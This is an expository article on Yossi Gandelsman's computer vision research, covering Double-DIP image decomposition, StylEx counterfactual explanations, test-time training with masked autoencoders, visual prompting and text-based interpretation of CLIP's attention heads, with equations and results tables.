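# Yossi Gandelsman: from image decomposition to interpreting vision models

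## Image decomposition at the Weizmann Institute and explaining classifiers at Google, to 2021

Yossi Gandelsman is a computer vision researcher who works on interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. He is known in that field mainly for methods that describe in ordinary words the internal parts of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC) appointed him assistant professor, starting in autumn 2026.

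Gandelsman worked on decomposing images before he turned to interpreting models. His earliest paper listed in the bibliography dblp is *Double-DIP* (Gandelsman, Shocher and Irani, 2018), which appeared online that December and at the CVPR conference in 2019. He worked on it at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, where he took an M.Sc. with Michal Irani. By March 2020, when he and his colleagues posted *Semantic Pyramid for Image Generation* (Shocher, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2020), he had moved to Google Research. In a biography for the graphics conference SIGGRAPH Asia (2022), he recalls working there on image-generating models as a software engineer in William Freeman's team, which his website calls the Perception Team. He then went to UC Berkeley for a Ph.D. with Alexei Efros.

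A neural network passes its input through a series of layers and represents it at each layer as a list of numbers, or vector. Each coordinate of that vector is a neuron. A neuron's value for a given image is its activation, and researchers can look up which images produce high activations. Gandelsman's early papers mostly use convolutional networks, in which each layer slides the same small filters across the whole image. From the end of 2021 he turned largely to vision transformers (ViTs), which cut the image into patches, turn each patch into a vector called a token, and update the tokens with alternating attention and MLP layers. An attention layer moves information between tokens. It has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head adds to a token a weighted sum of information from the tokens, with weights that depend on their content. An MLP layer then processes each token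 separately. In these models, "neuron" means one hidden unit of an MLP layer.

### A single image as training data

Irani's group had worked for years with the fact that small patches repeat within a photograph. In *Internal Statistics of a Single Natural Image*, Zontak and Irani (2011) measured this repetition. For each patch of 5 × 5 pixels, they searched for the closest match, first elsewhere in the same photograph and in shrunken copies of it, then in a collection of other photographs. For smooth patches, a collection of 40 or fewer photographs did about as well as the photograph itself. For patches with edges and corners, which hold most of the detail, the collection had to contain hundreds of photographs. This result applies to collections of general photographs; Zontak and Irani note that a small database of a single class of image can be extremely useful.

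Internal learning exploits this repetition by fitting a model to the single image being processed. Shocher, Cohen and Irani (2017), in *"Zero-Shot" Super-Resolution using Deep Internal Learning*, illustrate it with a photograph of a building whose smallest balconies have handrails too fine to make out. A larger balcony in the same picture shows the missing detail, but leading networks trained on other photographs failed to recover the rails. Haze and blur weaken the repetition, according to the Weizmann Institute's *The Internal Statistics of Natural Images and Videos*, so it can be used to guide their removal. Tirer, Giryes and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Internal Learning*, still argue that a training set may represent a given image poorly, and that the image itself can then provide further training data.

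The other ingredient came from outside the group. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, took a convolutional network of about two million weights, set the weights at random and gave it a fixed block of random noise z as input. They then adjusted the weights θ by gradient descent to bring the output f_θ(z) close to a single target image x₀, minimising

‖f_θ(z) − x₀‖²

The network is fitted to a single image. Given enough time, it can reproduce almost any target, including pure noise, but it reproduces some targets much sooner than others. Ulyanov and colleagues tested four: a photograph, the photograph with noise added, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and noise alone. The error fell quickly for the first two and slowly for the others. Stopping the fitting early therefore recovers the structure of a noisy photograph without most of its noise.

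On nine standard colour images, this early stopping gave a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, a measure in decibels of closeness to the true image, where higher is better) of 29.22. Averaging over iterations and over two runs raised it to 31.00, compared with 31.42 for a leading method that also needs no pretraining. Stopping too late makes the result worse. In one example with a JPEG file, the picture was clean after 2,400 iterations, but by 50,000 the network had also reproduced the compression artefacts.

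Ulyanov and colleagues attributed the gap between natural images and noise to the structure of the network. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) reports the same gap in a second, simpler architecture. The survey *Unsupervised approaches based on optimal transport and convex analysis for inverse problems* (2023) attributes the method's success to the dynamics of the optimiser as well as to the architecture.

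### Double-DIP

Double-DIP fits several of these untrained networks to one picture at the same time. Suppose the picture I is a blend of two layers. Two networks, each with its own random noise as input, generate candidate layers y₁ and y₂. A third generates a mask m, whose value at each pixel, between 0 and 1, sets how much of each layer shows there. Together they produce a reconstruction

Î = m·y₁ + (1 − m)·y₂

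and gradient descent adjusts all the networks jointly to minimise

Loss = ‖I − Î‖ + α·Loss_excl + β·Loss_reg

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The exclusion term penalises correlation between the gradients of y₁ and y₂, so each edge tends to appear in only one layer. The regularisation term constrains the mask and depends on the task. The coefficients α and β weight the exclusion and regularisation terms. Processing one image takes a few minutes on a single GPU.

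Nothing in the first term favours sensible layers. It would fall to zero if y₁ were simply the whole photograph and m were 1 everywhere. The method depends on a further claim, that a convolutional network fits one coherent layer more easily than a mixture of two. Gandelsman and colleagues support it with a piece of information theory and an experiment. If X and Y are independent random variables, the entropy (average unpredictability) of their sum is at least as large as that of either one:

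max{H(X), H(Y)} ≤ H(X + Y)

A blend of two unrelated textures should therefore contain a wider variety of patches than either texture does. This inequality alone does not show how fast a network fits an image, so the argument depends on the experiment. The researchers fitted a single network to one texture, then to another, then to the two superimposed. The superimposed image took longer to fit, and its error was larger than the sum of the other two. The same happened with 100 random pairs of natural photographs, where the gap was even wider, and with images that joined the left half of one photograph to the right half of another.

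They attribute this to convolution. Because a network applies the same filters at every position, it easily produces patches that resemble each other, and two networks trained together end up dividing the patches by resemblance. Irani told a reporter she was surprised at how easily this happened, in a 2019 news article that BINUS University reposted as *AI Can Edit Photos With Zero Experience*.

This formula covers several old problems in computer vision. In segmentation, y₁ is the foreground and y₂ the background, and the regularisation term is (Σ|m(x) − 0.5|)⁻¹, which shrinks as the mask values move from 0.5 towards 0 or 1. In a photograph taken through a window, y₁ is the scene behind the glass, y₂ is the reflection, and m is usually one number for the whole image. A watermark counts as a reflection whose strength varies across the image. For video, one network generates all the frames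 of a layer, since the patches in a layer change little between frames.

Haze needs more changes. The standard model of a hazy photograph is

I(x) = t(x)·J(x) + (1 − t(x))·A(x)

where J is the clear scene, A is the airlight (the colour that the haze itself contributes) and t is the transmission, the share of the scene's light that gets through, which decays exponentially with distance. So J takes the place of y₁, A that of y₂, and t that of the mask. Most earlier methods assumed one airlight colour for the entire image, an assumption that tends to fail at dawn and dusk, when the sun is low. Double-DIP lets A vary across the picture. A smoothness penalty applies to t, and an extra loss term keeps A near a single starting colour, which comes from an older dehazing method by Bahat and Irani.

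The paper's only numerical comparison is on dehazing. On O-HAZE, a set of outdoor photographs with and without haze, Double-DIP scored a PSNR of 18.815, second among nine methods. The top score, 19.071, went to a network that Ren and colleagues had trained on synthetic pairs of hazy and clear images. Bahat and Irani's method came third at 18.640, so the gain over the group's earlier work was less than 0.2 decibels. Gandelsman and colleagues also judged their results the best by eye on other photographs, and gave examples as evidence. They made no such claim for segmentation, where they expected that systems trained on labelled examples might do better.

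The harder problem is that many different splits satisfy the equation. Even with two pure textures, a constant colour can move from one layer to the other without changing the sum. When a layer contains several unrelated regions, textures can also swap layers region by region, and Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that this affects almost every natural photograph. For segmentation, they use a crude saliency map, an automatic guess at which regions stand out, to steer one network towards those regions and the other towards the rest for the first few iterations. Reflections are harder to separate because every pixel mixes two values, so the method generally needs either a video or two photographs that blend the same layers in different proportions.

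Watermark removal needs either two or three images with the same mark or a rough box that the user draws around it. With a box, Double-DIP removed the mark from a tennis photograph that Dekel and colleagues had presented in 2017 as immune to their own removal method. The paper calls all this totally unsupervised, which is true in that there are no training images, but the results depend a fair amount on the hints.

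### What a classifier keeps, and what changes its decision

Ulyanov and colleagues had already applied the deep image prior to a trained model. They fitted an untrained network until its output image produced the same activations as a photograph in a given layer of AlexNet, an image classifier. Any difference between the two images was information that the layer had discarded. Shocher and colleagues worked on this inversion problem at Google. Earlier methods for inverting deep layers produced blurry images, and only one image for each set of activations even though many would match.

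They addressed this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator trains against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator mirrors a fixed scene classifier, VGG-16, stage by stage. In the default training step, it receives random noise and the classifier's activations from one randomly chosen level. One loss term requires the generated image to reproduce those activations when passed back through the classifier, and another rewards variety.

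Images generated from deeper layers differ more from the original. Those from the fourth stage keep its geometry and texture, with small shifts in lighting and colour. Those from the last layers rearrange the overall shape of a castle but keep its towers and small windows, in new places. This suggests that the classifier's late layers encode local parts more faithfully than global layout, though the evidence comes from inspecting samples by eye, and the generator fills in any information the layer lacks.

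A layer may retain information that doesn't affect the classifier's decision. Heatmaps, the usual tool for explaining a decision, mark the region that mattered, but they are poor at showing that size or colour mattered and don't show which change would alter the outcome. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021), also done at Google, instead generated counterfactual images, such as the same cat with larger pupils, and showed them with the classifier's new probability for "cat".

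Their system, StylEx, builds on StyleGAN2, a generator with a long list of internal controls called style coordinates. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman had found in 2020 that single coordinates often govern a single visible attribute. Ordinary StyleGAN2 training takes no account of any classifier, however, and can miss the details on which one relies. StylEx therefore includes the classifier C in the generator's training. An encoder compresses a photograph x into a vector, and the generator turns that vector, together with the output C(x), into a reconstruction x′. To the usual GAN and reconstruction losses Lang and colleagues add

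Loss_cls = D_KL[C(x′) ‖ C(x)]

a divergence that grows as the classifier's output on the reconstruction departs from its output on the original.

The AttFind search procedure then looks for the coordinates that matter to a class y. It starts with images that C assigns to other classes, shifts each coordinate up and down in every image, and records the change in the score for y. AttFind adds the coordinate and direction with the largest average gain to a list. It then removes the images on which that change had a large effect and repeats the search on the rest until no images remain or the list is full. The generator's training matters because AttFind can only find attributes that the generator can draw.

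Lang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random images per classifier, changing up to ten attributes in each image and counting how often the classifier's decision flipped. They compared StylEx's results with those from the same search on an ordinary StyleGAN2 and from Wu and colleagues' method for selecting coordinates.

| Classifier | StylEx | AttFind, ordinary StyleGAN2 | Wu and colleagues' selection |
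|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Including the classifier in training made almost no difference on faces, but it was essential on retinal scans, because without it the generator produced only healthy eyes. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten attributes was seldom enough to flip the classifier's output, but changing forty flipped it for 94 per cent of the images. For leaves and retinas, the top attributes matched known signs of disease. Lang and colleagues warn, however, that a flipped output shows what the classifier depends on, which may be a bias from its training data and not a reliable guide to the true label.

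They also ran two user studies. In the first, people watched animations of two attributes and picked the one that matched a pair of examples. They were right 92 to 98 per cent of the time with StylEx, depending on the classifier, and 65 to 91 per cent with the coordinates of Wu and colleagues. In the second, a separate group described each change in one to four words. For every StylEx coordinate but one, all the descriptions shared a word. For example, everyone wrote "glasses" for the top attribute of the age classifier. The descriptions shared a word for fewer than half of the coordinates of Wu and colleagues.

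Both studies tested whether people could recognise the attributes, not whether they could predict the classifier's decisions. The difference matters because people can recognise attributes that rarely change those decisions. In the leaf results, users recognised the two methods' attributes about equally well, at 92 and 91 per cent, but the rival method's attributes flipped only 14.6 per cent of the classifier's decisions.

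## Test-time training and visual prompting at Berkeley, 2022

Gandelsman had begun his Ph.D. in electrical engineering and computer sciences at Berkeley by 2022, when he wrote his SIGGRAPH Asia biography. He was still there, and was also a visiting researcher at Meta, when he gave the talk *Interpreting the Inner Workings of Vision Models* (2025) at the Technion in Israel on 21 January 2025. He completed the degree before the TTIC post was due to begin. A Berkeley Fellowship funded him in 2022, and his TTIC faculty profile, *Dr. Yossi Gandelsman*, also lists a Google Fellowship. On his website, Gandelsman mentions spending a few months during the Ph.D. as a research scientist at Meta, Adobe and Transluce, an AI research lab.

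Gandelsman was joint first author of two papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2022. One shows how to adapt a classifier to images unlike those in its training data, and the other how to give an image model new tasks without changing its weights. Both build on the masked autoencoder (MAE), which Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in 2021.

An MAE hides a random 75 per cent of an image's patches, typically 147 out of 196. The encoder, a large ViT, processes only the 49 visible patches. The decoder, a smaller ViT, receives the resulting tokens along with a placeholder for each hidden patch, and predicts the missing pixels. Training reduces the mean squared difference between the predicted and real pixels, so it needs no labels. Researchers then usually discard the decoder and attach a classifier to the encoder. They can train the two together (fine-tuning) or freeze the encoder and train only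 the classifier (probing).

### Training on the test image

Classifiers make more mistakes when noise, blur or fog makes test images look different from the training images. In 2020 Yu Sun, Efros and colleagues proposed test-time training, in which the model trains briefly on each test image before classifying it. Because the test image has no label, they rotated it by a multiple of 90 degrees and trained the model to predict the angle. This task can be too easy, as in an outdoor scene where the horizon reveals the angle, or too hard, as with a frog photographed from above, which looks equally plausible in every orientation.

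Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, replaced rotation with the MAE's own task. Double-DIP had also fitted networks to a single image, but it started from random weights. Here the encoder f and decoder g start from weights f₀ and g₀, which come from MAE training on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The researchers freeze f₀ and train a classifier h on the ImageNet labels:

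h₀ = argmin_h (1/n) Σ l_m(h(f₀(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

The loss l_m is large when the classifier gives a low probability to the correct label yᵢ. The classifier is itself a ViT, with 86 million parameters.

Freezing the encoder matters because fine-tuning would specialise it for recognition. Training on the test image would then shift it back towards reconstruction and destroy features the classifier relied on.

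When a test image x arrives, the encoder and decoder train on it alone:

f_x, g_x = argmin_{f,g} l_s(g(f(mask(x))), x)

Here l_s is the reconstruction error on the hidden patches. Gradient descent starts from f₀ and g₀ and runs for 20 steps. Each step uses 128 copies of the image, each with a different random set of patches hidden. The updated encoder then processes the whole image, and the unchanged classifier makes the prediction h₀(f_x(x)).

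After each prediction, the researchers discard the new weights and restore f₀ and g₀. The next image may have a different corruption, or none, and resetting the weights avoids the assumption that any two test images are alike. Resetting also makes overfitting harmless, because each updated encoder is used on only one image.

The choice of optimiser mattered. With AdamW, which was used to train the MAE, accuracy fell if the updates went on too long, as with the deep image prior. There is no way to tell from a single unlabelled image when to stop. Stochastic gradient descent with momentum avoided the problem, and accuracy was still rising after 20 steps.

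The main test was ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Gandelsman and colleagues left out training augmentations such as random changes in brightness and contrast because these resemble the test corruptions and would have inflated the results. The table shows percentage accuracy at the highest severity for seven of the corruptions, and the mean over all 15.

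| Corruption | Frozen encoder, no test-time training | Fine-tuned model, no test-time training | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 68.3 | 67.5 | 69.1 |
| Contrast | 6.4 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 17.4 | 22.0 | 30.5 |
| Glass blur | 18.4 | 15.7 | 36.9 |
| Elastic distortion | 31.6 | 32.4 | 50.7 |
| JPEG compression | 51.2 | 51.2 | 63.0 |
| Snow | 35.9 | 37.6 | 42.8 |
| Mean of all 15 | 32.1 | 34.4 | 43.3 |

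Test-time training gave the best result on every corruption, though on average the model still misclassified more than half of the corrupted images. Accuracy also rose from 15.3 to 21.3 per cent on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that popular models get wrong, and from 31.3 to 38.9 per cent on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions. The gains were much smaller on American yearbook portraits spanning a century. The model was trained on an earlier quarter of the pictures and then classified gender in the most recent quarter. In two of the three experiments, accuracy rose by only 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points, or about 10 and 15 images out of 5,062, and the researchers gave no error bars.

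The method can also reduce accuracy. In runs with 10 steps instead of 20, accuracy fell from 51.0 to 49.7 per cent on mild elastic distortion and by about half a percentage point on the two most severe levels of brightness. Hiding 90 per cent of the patches during test-time training did more damage, reducing accuracy on severe snow to 27.2 per cent, compared with 35.9 per cent for the model with no updates.

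Before classifying an image, the method processes 2,560 masked copies of it and computes gradients for them, whereas an ordinary classifier processes each image once. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slower but give no time per image. They ran most experiments on four A100 GPUs.

### Bias and variance

Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the gains to a compromise between bias and variance. A fixed model is biased because it depends entirely on training data that do not represent the corrupted images. Training a new model on the test image alone would remove that bias, but the result would vary greatly from image to image because one image is very little data. Test-time training starts from trained weights and adjusts them to the test image, which gives less bias than the fixed model and less variance than the new one.

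They proved a version of this for linear models, using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, in place of the MAE. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the training inputs and u₁ its leading eigenvector, the direction of greatest variation. The correct answer for a clean input x is y = w·u₁ᵀx, where w is a known number. The model receives only x̃ = Rx, where R is an unknown orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection). A fixed model predicts w·u₁ᵀx̃. The adapted model first mixes the test input into the covariance matrix,

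M(α) = (1 − α)·Σ + α·x̃x̃ᵀ

and then predicts w·v₁ᵀx̃, where v₁ is the leading eigenvector of M(α). Setting α to 0 gives the fixed model, and setting it to 1 discards the training data. According to the theorem, some α above 0 has a lower expected error than α = 0.

This guarantee is fairly weak. It gives no way to choose α, and the proof assumes that the corruption rotates the leading direction by less than 90 degrees. Gandelsman and colleagues call that assumption very mild, though it excludes large rotations. The guarantee applies to PCA, which they believe is closely related to a masked ViT, so the evidence for the method itself is the accuracy figures.

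### Test-time training since 2022

The researchers expected more from video, where a model can also train on earlier frames. Gandelsman co-authored *Test-Time Training on Video Streams*, which dblp lists under 2023. *Forget, Anticipate and Adapt* (2026) applies the method to long videos, but trains the network to predict the next frame instead of reconstructing the current one.

Test-time training is also used as a form of memory for long inputs. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, including Yu Sun, keep training a language model on the text it is processing, so that its updated weights store a compressed version of the earlier text. They also optimise the starting weights for performance after these updates, which the 2022 method did not do. As the context grew to 128,000 tokens (pieces of text), their 3-billion-parameter model kept up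 in performance with a transformer that attends to the whole context, and at that length it ran 2.7 times as fast. *tttLRM* (2026) and *Scal3R* (2026) use similar updates to reconstruct 3D scenes, and in *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) all the layers of a network share the updated weights.

### Prompting with images

A user can give a language model a new task by typing a French sentence, its English translation and a second French sentence. The model then translates the second sentence without any change to its weights. In *Visual Prompting via Image Inpainting*, Bar, Gandelsman and colleagues (2022) applied the same approach to images.

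The visual prompt is a grid of four cells. The top row holds an example of the task, such as a photograph of a dog beside a black-and-white mask marking the dog's outline. The bottom row holds a new photograph and an empty cell. A model trained to fill holes in images, a task known as inpainting, fills the empty cell. If it continues the pattern, it produces a mask for the new photograph. The same procedure works for any task whose output is an image.

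An ordinary MAE fills holes with blurry pixels, partly because the average of the plausible completions minimises squared error. Bar and colleagues therefore trained theirs to predict an entry from a fixed codebook for each hidden patch. The codebook comes from VQGAN, an image-generating model, whose decoder turns the predicted entries into pixels. They call the combination MAE-VQGAN.

The method needed unusual training data, because photographs rarely come in grids and a model trained on them does not learn to relate one cell to another. But computer vision papers are full of figures that set photographs beside their masks, edge maps or restyled versions, and the content of a hidden panel can often be inferred from its neighbours. Bar and colleagues collected 88,645 figures from 23,302 papers posted between 2010 and 2022, using a classifier trained on 2,000 hand-labelled images to filter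 out graphs and charts. They trained the model on random crops of these figures, with no information about where the panels were or what they illustrated.

The researchers checked 100 of the figures by hand and found that 84 were grids, of which 9 included masks and 11 included boxes around objects. The tasks in the experiments were therefore only partly new to the model, since the training data contained unlabelled examples of them. Memorisation of test images seems a smaller concern, because a search based on CLIP found only one of 100 test photographs among the figures, and it appeared without its mask.

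The researchers tested three tasks with one example each. They scored segmentation and detection by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions as a percentage of the area they cover together. They scored colourisation by mean squared error on pixels and by LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. Lower is better for both colourisation measures.

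| Model and training data | Segmentation (mIoU) | Detection (mIoU) | Colourisation (squared error) | Colourisation (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the example's output | 14.9 | 12.8 | 2.63 | 0.75 |
| MAE, ImageNet | 4.3 | 1.7 | 1.13 | 0.87 |
| MAE, figures | 19.6 | 5.4 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| MAE-VQGAN, ImageNet | 5.3 | 3.0 | 3.31 | 0.75 |
| MAE-VQGAN, figures | 27.2 | 25.0 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

Training data made a large difference. When trained on ImageNet alone, both models did worse at segmentation and detection than a baseline that copied the example's mask into the empty cell. Training MAE-VQGAN on figures instead multiplied its segmentation score by five and its detection score by eight, and adding ImageNet to the figures improved segmentation further. In colourisation, MAE-VQGAN had the lowest LPIPS, but the plain MAE had the lower squared error, as one would expect if the plain MAE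 produces blurrier images.

Visual prompting scored well below specialised systems. With a better layout, MAE-VQGAN averaged 31.6 on segmentation. Two systems designed for segmentation from a single example averaged 56.2 and 63.7, but they worked at higher resolution and had trained on thousands of labelled masks. An MAE fine-tuned on 16 labelled images per class scored 15.9, though this comparison somewhat favours prompting because the fine-tuned model was pretrained on ImageNet and not on figures.

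Results also depended on how the prompt looked. Placing each input above its output, instead of beside it, accounted for the rise from 27.2 to 31.6. Drawing the masks in purple and yellow then lowered the score to 28.5. Extra examples helped, but the model did worse when tasks were combined. On simple coloured shapes, the plain MAE trained on figures scored 70.2 when it had to change the colour, 44.0 when it had to change the shape, and 19.3 when it had to change both. A single example can also be ambiguous, and the model did worse when the example's input and output were misaligned. Bar and colleagues wrote that they "do not have a good answer" as to why filling holes works for so many tasks.

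Gandelsman returned to the ambiguity problem a year later in *IMProv* (Xu, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023), which added a written description of the task to the grid. By 2025 large video models could do many such tasks from a written instruction and an input image, with no worked example. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Google DeepMind's Veo 3 on tasks it had not been specifically trained for, including segmentation, edge detection and mazes. They also gave it two-by-two grids with a missing cell, much like those of 2022. Veo 3 reached 74 mIoU on 50 easy segmentation images, counting the best frame from ten attempts at each, but specialised models remained ahead.

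*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) describes extending this approach to medical images, including outlining anatomy in CT scans. Video models are still sensitive to the prompt. Wiedemer and colleagues found that asking Veo 3 for a green background instead of a white one raised its segmentation score from 66 to 74, and that results from the best and worst prompts on one pattern-completion task differed by 64 percentage points. Prompt design remains a research subject, for instance in *Visual prompt engineering for video models* (2026).

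## Describing the parts of CLIP in text, 2023 to 2025

The 2022 papers adapted vision models or gave them new tasks without examining how they worked inside. In 2023 Gandelsman began studying the inner workings of CLIP, which OpenAI had introduced in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors in the same space. Training on images and captions from the web increases the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between each image and its own caption, and decreases it between the image and other captions. CLIP can then classify images with no further training, which is called zero-shot classification. It encodes a phrase such as "An image of a Chihuahua" for each class and picks the class whose vector is most similar to the image's.

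If a component inside CLIP's image encoder produces a vector in the shared space, researchers can get a description automatically by comparing that vector with text. In *Explaining in Style*, people had to look at each attribute and name it themselves.

Gandelsman worked on this with Efros and Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor of statistics and computer science. Steinhardt also co-founded and runs Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems, according to *Jacob Steinhardt*, a profile from the AI safety research programme MATS. Gandelsman spent part of the Ph.D. at Transluce, but both of their CLIP papers list only Berkeley as the affiliation.

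### Splitting the output into patches, layers and heads

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, started from the way a ViT computes its output. Each layer adds its result to the tokens instead of replacing them. Besides the patch tokens there is a class token, which starts out the same for every image and gathers information from the patches. CLIP's output is the final class token multiplied by a fixed matrix P, which maps it into the shared space. Since the class token is a running sum, the output is a sum as well:

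M(I) = P·z₀ + Σ P·(attention outputs) + Σ P·(MLP outputs)

Here z₀ is the initial class token, and the sums run over what each layer adds to it.

The attention outputs split further. In layer l, head h gives token i a weight α(i,l,h), multiplies the token by a matrix W(l,h), and adds up the results over all tokens. The contribution of a single patch through a single head is therefore

c(i,l,h) = P · α(i,l,h) · W(l,h) · z(i,l−1)

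where z(i,l−1) is token i as it enters the layer. Adding these terms over patches gives the direct effect of a head, and adding them over layers and heads gives the direct effect of a patch. The dot product of either with the vector for a description measures how far that head or patch moves the image towards the description. (CLIP also normalises the class token before applying P. The researchers record the scaling for each image and fold it into the terms.)

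This sum is exact, but it leaves out indirect effects. The token z(i,l−1) contains the results of earlier layers, and the sum attributes all of them to the head that passes them on.

To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation, replacing a component's direct effect with its average over the ImageNet validation images. This removes the part of the effect that is specific to each image. Ablating all the MLPs reduced zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 75.25 to 74.12 per cent in ViT-L, from 70.22 to 67.04 in the smaller ViT-B and from 77.95 to 76.30 in the larger ViT-H. The MLPs still matter indirectly, because later attention layers use their output. Accuracy also changed little when the researchers ablated every attention layer except the last four, but it fell drastically when they ablated those four. In ViT-L, that left 64 heads to explain.

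### TextSpan

TextSpan searches for a short list of descriptions that accounts for most of the variation in one head's output. It takes the head's direct effects across many images and a large pool of candidate descriptions encoded by CLIP. For every candidate, it computes the dot product with each of the head's outputs and measures the variance of the results. It picks the candidate with the highest variance, removes that candidate's direction from the outputs and the remaining candidates, and repeats.

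Suppose a head outputs (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) on four images, and the candidates are "red" at (1, 0), "scarlet" at (0.9, 0.1) and "round" at (0, 1).

| Candidate | Variance in round one | Variance in round two |
|---|---|---|
| "red" | 2 | already chosen |
| "scarlet" | 1.625 | 0.005 |
| "round" | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The algorithm picks "red" first. It then removes the direction of "red" by setting the first coordinate of every vector to zero, which reduces "scarlet" to (0, 0.1) and leaves "round" unchanged. It therefore picks "round" next, although "scarlet" initially ranked second. Without the removal step, the list would fill up with near-synonyms.

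The pool held 3,498 descriptions. ChatGPT wrote a general set, and the researchers then asked it for more examples of patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. For some heads in ViT-L, the top descriptions share an obvious theme. One head's list begins with "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". Another head's list describes photographs taken in Arizona, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus and Seoul. Other heads seem to specialise in counting, letters, colours or textures.

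Many heads have no such theme. The top five descriptions for one of them are a police car, a picture taken in Laos, a remote alpine chalet, a small object and a desert sandstorm. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such a head may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack the right description, or that the head may have a clear role only in combination with others. TextSpan cannot distinguish between these possibilities, since it always returns the best list it can make from the pool.

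As an overall check, the researchers replaced each late head's output with its projection onto 60 descriptions and mean-ablated everything else. Accuracy was 72.77 per cent, compared with 75.25 for the full model. This is limited evidence for the descriptions, because each head's output in ViT-L has at most 64 dimensions, and 60 descriptions can cover nearly all of them whether or not they mean anything. Better evidence is that the ChatGPT descriptions gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors at every list size from 10 to 60.

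### Removing a misleading cue and locating objects

The head labels had a practical use on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbird and landbird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Classifiers tend to rely on the background, so they do badly on landbirds over water and waterbirds over land. The usual measure is accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Gandelsman and colleagues labelled the heads by hand from their TextSpan lists, then mean-ablated the direct effects of every head labelled as dealing with location. For comparison, they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times, and kept the best result.

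| Model | No ablation | Best random ablation | Location heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

In ViT-L, accuracy on the worst group, landbirds over water, rose by 25 percentage points, while accuracy on waterbirds over water fell by one. But the best random ablation raised worst-group accuracy by ten points, so the labels explain only part of the gain. Removing heads sometimes helps for other reasons. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports that ablating a single detrimental head can raise CLIP's mean recall on a retrieval task by up to 1.2 per cent.

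ViT-H, the largest model, improved least. Its worst group was waterbirds over land, but even over water it classified only 69.8 per cent of waterbirds correctly before the ablation and 62.3 per cent after it. Some of its errors therefore probably had little to do with the background.

Grouping the terms by patch instead of by head shows where in the image a description applies. The researchers scored each patch against "An image of a" followed by the class name, subtracted the average score over all ImageNet classes, and applied a threshold to separate object from background. On 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-drawn outlines, this reached 54.50 mIoU, compared with 47.47 for the next best explanation method. Grouping the terms by both patch and head shows which parts of the image produce a particular head's score. For one image, a location head's highest-scoring description was "Photo taken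 in Paris, France", and that score came from the patches showing the Eiffel Tower.

### Testing the head labels

Labelling heads by hand is slow and subjective. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024), Madasu, Lal and colleagues, including Gandelsman, gave ChatGPT five hand-labelled heads as examples and had it label the other heads in six CLIP models. They then checked by hand whether at least three of each head's top five descriptions fitted its label. The share of heads that met this test ranged from 14.5 per cent in one small model to 56.2 per cent in a version of ViT-L, and was generally higher in larger models.

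In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) continued this work without Gandelsman and set a stricter standard: three language models had to judge that all five of a head's descriptions fit its label. Between 16.7 and 32.8 per cent of the late heads met this standard. They then disabled heads by setting their attention weights to zero, which also removes the heads' influence on later layers.

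In OpenAI's ViT-B-16, disabling the consistent heads labelled "locations" reduced accuracy at recognising the country in a photograph from 22.81 to 14.09 per cent. In the object-recognition experiments, disabling heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. This is good evidence that the location labels describe what those heads do. Larger models are harder to disrupt. Disabling the object heads of a ViT-L reduced accuracy only from 92.1 to 91.25 per cent, which Madasu and colleagues attribute to redundancy.

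They also claim that consistent heads generally matter more than inconsistent ones. On two of their datasets, CIFAR-100 and Food-101, disabling the consistent heads reduced performance more in all six models, but on CIFAR-10 this was true of only three. The comparison is also uneven because a model can have many more consistent heads than inconsistent ones. OpenAI's ViT-B-16, for example, has ten consistent heads and four inconsistent ones. In a fairer control, disabling the same number of other heads, chosen at random, reduced performance much less than disabling the consistent ones.

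A label could also be wrong because the images used to find it lacked some concept. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) avoids this by using no images. It breaks a head's weight matrix into its strongest input and output directions and describes those in text. Its labels agree with TextSpan's for many heads, including a head for letters.

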